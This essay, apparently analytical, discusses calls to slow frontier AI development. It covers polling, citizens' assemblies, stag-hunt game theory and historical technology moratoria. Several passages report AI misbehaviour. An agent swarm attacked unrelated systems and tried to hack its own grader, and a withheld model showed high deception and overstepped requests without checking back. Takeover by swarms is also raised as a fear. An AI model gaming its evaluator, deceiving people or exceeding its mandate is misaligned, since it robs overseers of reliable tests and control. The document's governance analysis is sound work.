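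Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because companies now use their models to help build the next ones. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

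He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not want to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on safety research. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

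Amodei also wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. Yet his three steps assign the work to evaluators, companies and governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has less to lose from a shared slowdown than one trying to catch up, so its rivals have reason to distrust any terms it proposes.

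On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already slowed down on its own by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

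Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Both may be right, because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay and can use whatever they discovered in the training run when it starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

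Two months earlier, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. OpenAI itself set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result.

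Neither company reported consulting the public beforehand, which is unsurprising for decisions made within weeks on confidential test results. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is different because Congress would have time to consult the public. The bill would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

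*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, describes an advisory board of AI experts and mentions no role for lay people. The bill's pause would end once the department was running and had clear rules and a way to review models. That is more definite than a promise to wait for more science, but whoever controls the department would decide how long the pause lasts. A president could end it by approving weak rules in a month or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops lasted partly because parliament stopped preparing the rules that would have replaced it.

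President Trump has rejected a slowdown and argued that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 29 September he and the companies' executives signed an accord on safety. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive the reports.

### What polls show and what they leave open

Pollsters have asked the public what companies and governments have not. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five American surveys with their exact wording:

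| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) development | 55% |

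*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent of respondents favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) cites another September poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

Many surveys have established unease on this scale, but it is less clear how many people want companies to act on it. Quinnipiac and CBS asked the most similar questions, about a week apart, yet their totals differ by 22 points. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, and Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of the rest. Its options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which also implies that nobody has evaluated it yet. CBS gave no reason and no end point. More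 than twice as many people wanted to stop outright when the question included the condition. Citizens' panels have likewise preferred conditions to outright bans.

People can also think AI is developing too fast without wanting companies to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

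None of the five questions mentioned how long a slowdown should last. "Slow down" could mean Anthropic's six weeks or the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. The questions didn't mention any downside either. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, some patients would die because of a one-year delay. The questions also left out China, so someone who would pause only if China did too had the same answers to choose from as someone who would pause regardless.

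A longer questionnaire could cover all this, but people would answer on the spot about matters few have considered, such as how far Chinese companies are behind. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says that polls can provide only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. A deliberative poll could provide more. In South Korea, more than a third of people were undecided about the two reactors at first, and studying the subject mainly helped them choose a side. Only 1 to 7 per cent answered "don't know" in the three AI polls that report this. A deliberative poll would show whether Americans have firmer views on AI than Koreans had on reactors, or whether the questions made it too easy to give an opinion.

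### A global assembly as a witness among rivals

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development. With Andrew Sorota, they had already suggested that randomly selected citizens could help govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Patel and Wilson (2025) later argued in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly could counteract the race between states. They reported that work on one had begun, with climate as its first subject.

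*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the puzzle that the heads of AI companies agree they should slow down but carry on anyway. It describes a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument against binding domestic rules is "If we slow down, China wins," so ending the race with China would also remove the best excuse for the race among American companies.

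They compare both races to a "stag hunt", which game theorists named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each could catch a hare alone, a smaller but certain meal, but if anyone leaves to do so, the stag escapes. Here the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4 and racing at 3, and gets 0 if it slows down while its rival races:

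| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so the company should slow down only if p is above 75 per cent. No one has to force it to, but it must be fairly sure that its rival will slow down too. This is harder with more rivals. If there are four, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and the company should race.

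Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance, which requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification. But if a company engages the evaluators and defines the risk levels they check, their approval won't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. They would therefore add an assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

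The argument depends on the 3 in the table's lower left corner, which is the value to a company of racing while its rival slows down. If the company expects more than that, say 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness cannot solve it without penalties for cheating. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone. Someone who considers ruin unlikely, or who expects the winner to dominate the world economy, will put a higher number in that corner. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he would choose a higher number.

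Members of a citizens' assembly can't inspect a training run. They would have to rely on the evaluators' reports, so the assembly would add to trust only if rivals doubted the evaluators' independence more than their competence. It could help by choosing the evaluators and setting the risk levels. Selecting members would be difficult in China, where the authorities could screen the people invited or put pressure on those who accepted. American officials would then doubt those members' independence, which was supposed to make the assembly useful.

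### From chatbot consultations to referendums

Landemore has also proposed a wider process, in three tiers, to settle what AI is for and what it should never do. She would prefer several years of meetings in person but fears that there isn't time. Landemore therefore starts with what is quickest:

1. Chatbots ask people around the world what they want from AI, and language models turn the answers into an interim draft within months. The results would show differences between regions. Europeans might stress privacy, for example, while Africans stress development and control of their own data.
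2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

The faster tiers give the world at least a first draft if powerful AI arrives soon, and the slower tiers replace that draft if powerful AI takes longer.

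The first tier relies on companies such as OpenAI, whose chatbot had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, but it would still be an open call. Suppose 100 million people answered, about 1.2 per cent of the world's population and over a thousand times as many as in Anthropic's interviews. If the correlation between holding an opinion and answering were only 0.01, as in the calculation for *GM Nation?*, Meng's formula implies that their replies would be as informative about average world opinion as about 120 replies from people picked at random. A random survey of a few thousand people in each region would cost far less and measure opinion much better, although it would collect fewer ideas.

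Landemore accepts that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected them. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The later tiers, in which people discuss and correct the draft, are partly meant to bring in views that the models miss. Another worry is that outsiders could not see how a model had turned the answers into a draft. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, because their disagreements might leave a record. A few companies would still control all the models, and they would ask the questions and summarise the answers, as in their earlier exercises, but this time about limits on their own business.

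The final document would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but no court can enforce. Such a document might work as a statement of what AI is for, but a pause needs something more exact, such as a list of the training runs that must stop.

### Limits in advance and reviews afterwards

A division of labour may be more practical. Xiyue, in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), separates four tasks:

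| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it accepts | Citizens | The question is about values, and there is time to discuss it |
| Find out what went wrong in a technical incident | Experts | It needs speed and special knowledge, and some details may be dangerous to share |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits that citizens set beforehand | There is no time to convene an assembly |
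| Judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly | Citizens | They can compare what happened with the agreed limits |

For a pause, an assembly might meet before any crisis and decide that a company must stop training if its model attacks outside systems in a test, and may resume only when independent evaluators have found the cause. If such an attack occurred, officials would stop the training the same day. Some months later, the assembly would review whether they had stopped it too late or let it resume too early.

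OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed a standard that the company had set and could have relaxed. If citizens had set the standard, OpenAI would have had to explain its decision whether it released the model or withheld it.

But rules made in advance cover only the dangers people foresaw. An assembly that met at the start of 2026 might not have thought of a swarm of agents hacking its own grader. Officials would have had to stretch an old rule or act without one, so the assembly would need to meet again regularly. The line between values and expertise is also open to dispute. The seemingly technical question of whether a model is "deceptive" depends on how much misleading behaviour people will tolerate. Canada's nuclear waste organisation drew a similar line between technical and social questions, and its critics said it had kept control by doing so.

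### A citizens' track in UN talks

The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for a permanent place for the public in international negotiations. Dozens of organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Connected by Data, which ran the British People's Panel in 2023, is its interim secretariat. The campaign published its white paper in July 2026 and recommended steps for the next round of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

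A citizens track would connect local discussions with global forums, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. For instance, a village assembly in Uganda might discuss how AI affects farmers and send its conclusions to diplomats in Geneva. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had earlier listed designs including local dialogues with a common framework and an expert body that would commission discussions from existing assemblies. Using existing assemblies would save time, because a standing climate assembly could take up AI's environmental effects without recruiting new members.

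This is the least ambitious of the proposals about who decides, since governments would still negotiate and could ignore what they heard. It may also be the easiest to start, because nobody has to give up power. Its effect on a pause would depend on whether governments put a pause on the agenda. If they don't, local assemblies can still demand one, but the officials who receive the demand will have no instructions to discuss it.

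### How AI differs from earlier technologies

The comparison with nuclear power, GM crops and gene splicing is weakest on speed. Most past consultations took much longer than the intervals between recent AI models:

| Process | Duration |
|---|---|
| Canada's study of nuclear waste | Three years |
| CoRWM, on British nuclear waste | Two years and eight months |
| British decision on GM crops, from the call for a debate | More than two years |
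| French climate convention | Nine months |
| Cambridge moratorium on gene splicing | Seven months |
| South Korean reactor panel | About three months |
| Snohomish County assembly on AI | Three weekends in May and June |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that AI models went in four years from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. A committee that worked as long as CoRWM would have taken two-thirds of that time, but the Korean process would fit easily into the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei expected swarms to become much more dangerous.

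Longer consultations don't always involve more thought. CoRWM spent much of its time narrowing down 15 options, while the Korean panel had one question with two main answers. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports more than 1,000 hours of collective work in Snohomish County, or about 25 hours for each of the 40 residents who started. A national panel with a narrow question about a pause could probably report within four months. A global one would take longer, because its organisers would have to recruit members in dozens of countries and translate everything.

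Even four months is longer than Anthropic's delay. Amodei hopes that a slower pace will give the public time to deliberate, but then somebody has to slow AI down before the public has been heard. Cambridge and South Korea avoided this problem by stopping work first, for a short period and with a definite task to complete. A government could likewise stop the largest training runs for three or four months, hold a deliberative poll, and then let the runs resume or extend the halt.

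But a government can copy South Korea only if it has control over the companies. A state-owned company was building the Korean reactors, and Britain required official approval to grow any GM crop. No American law requires a company to get permission before training a model. Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block releases and dangerous training, as Lifland notes with approval. Until Congress grants that power, a panel could only advise companies, which would be free to ignore it.

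Secrecy is another difference. The residents on the Cambridge board could inspect Harvard's plans and ask for reports from its safety committee. AI companies withhold many test results and nearly all details of training, partly to protect them from rivals and partly because some information could help attackers. A panel could hear evaluators' conclusions without the dangerous details, but it would have to trust those conclusions. That trust is harder to ask for when the evaluators depend on the company for access.

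Rivalry between states matters more for AI than for any of the older cases, because a country that pauses is still exposed to models trained elsewhere. A citizens' panel would therefore have to consider how other governments might respond, and it could give a different answer for each response. It might support a two-year joint pause, for instance, but only a three-month pause if China refused to join. Such an answer would be more useful to a negotiator than any of the poll results.

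Frontier AI also has no single site. The people most at risk from a nuclear waste store vote on it, but nobody can volunteer to bear the risks of a frontier model for everyone else. A town that refuses a data centre is no safer from a model trained elsewhere.

### Objections and replies

Critics say assemblies are too slow. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of random selection, replies that an existing panel can reconvene quickly and so keep up with the technology. A panel that has already studied the subject can meet again to consider one new development, but not fast enough for an incident that unfolds over hours, which is why Xiyue leaves emergencies to officials. A panel that sits for years also loses some of its value, because its members become semi-professionals whom lobbyists can get to know.

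Others think the subject is too technical for the public. The Cambridge board is good evidence against this, because residents without experience of biological research wrote rules that impressed scientists on both sides. But the residents could build on detailed guidelines that experts had just agreed, whereas AI experts disagree about much more basic matters. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks very low risk would take many years. A panel can't settle that disagreement by listening to both men for a weekend, and ministers can't settle it either, but somebody has to choose how much risk to accept in the meantime. Citizens are as well placed to make that choice as anyone, provided the organisers tell them plainly what is still unknown.

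The danger of capture is harder to address. A lottery makes an assembly's membership hard to rig because, as advocates argue, nobody can know in advance whom to bribe or persuade. But it does not affect who writes the briefing, picks the speakers or pays for the assembly. In the French conference on GM crops, these choices influenced what the panel discussed. AI companies would be in an even stronger position, because they employ many of the leading experts and hold most of the evidence. Organizers could give the companies' opponents an equal share of the briefing, as in South Korea, but the opponents could not describe test results they had never seen.

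The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on randomly chosen assemblies, which meet for a limited time, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disbands after it reports, while companies continue to lobby. Unions, parties and campaign groups can keep up the pressure for years, though their members are self-selected. A recommendation to pause would probably need the support of both an assembly and these lasting groups, because ministers have often dropped a panel's advice when nobody powerful was asking for it.

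Finally, no assembly can give orders to another country. Landemore replies that governments which ignored a global statement might lose their reputation for taking the risks seriously, and that others could exclude them from joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. These penalties could influence a middle-sized country that needs foreign chips. They are unlikely to restrain the United States, whose companies design the best chips and run the leading laboratories, or China, which has kept developing AI despite years of American limits on chip exports.

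Supporters can also point to Europe, where ten EU citizens' panels have shown that people from many countries can deliberate together despite language barriers. About 2,000 randomly selected people have taken part. But the panels sent their recommendations to EU institutions that already had power over the member states, and national governments still refused to reopen the treaties. The United States and China share no such institution. A joint assembly could tell both governments that their citizens would accept a pause on the same terms, but the governments would still have to negotiate a pause, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.
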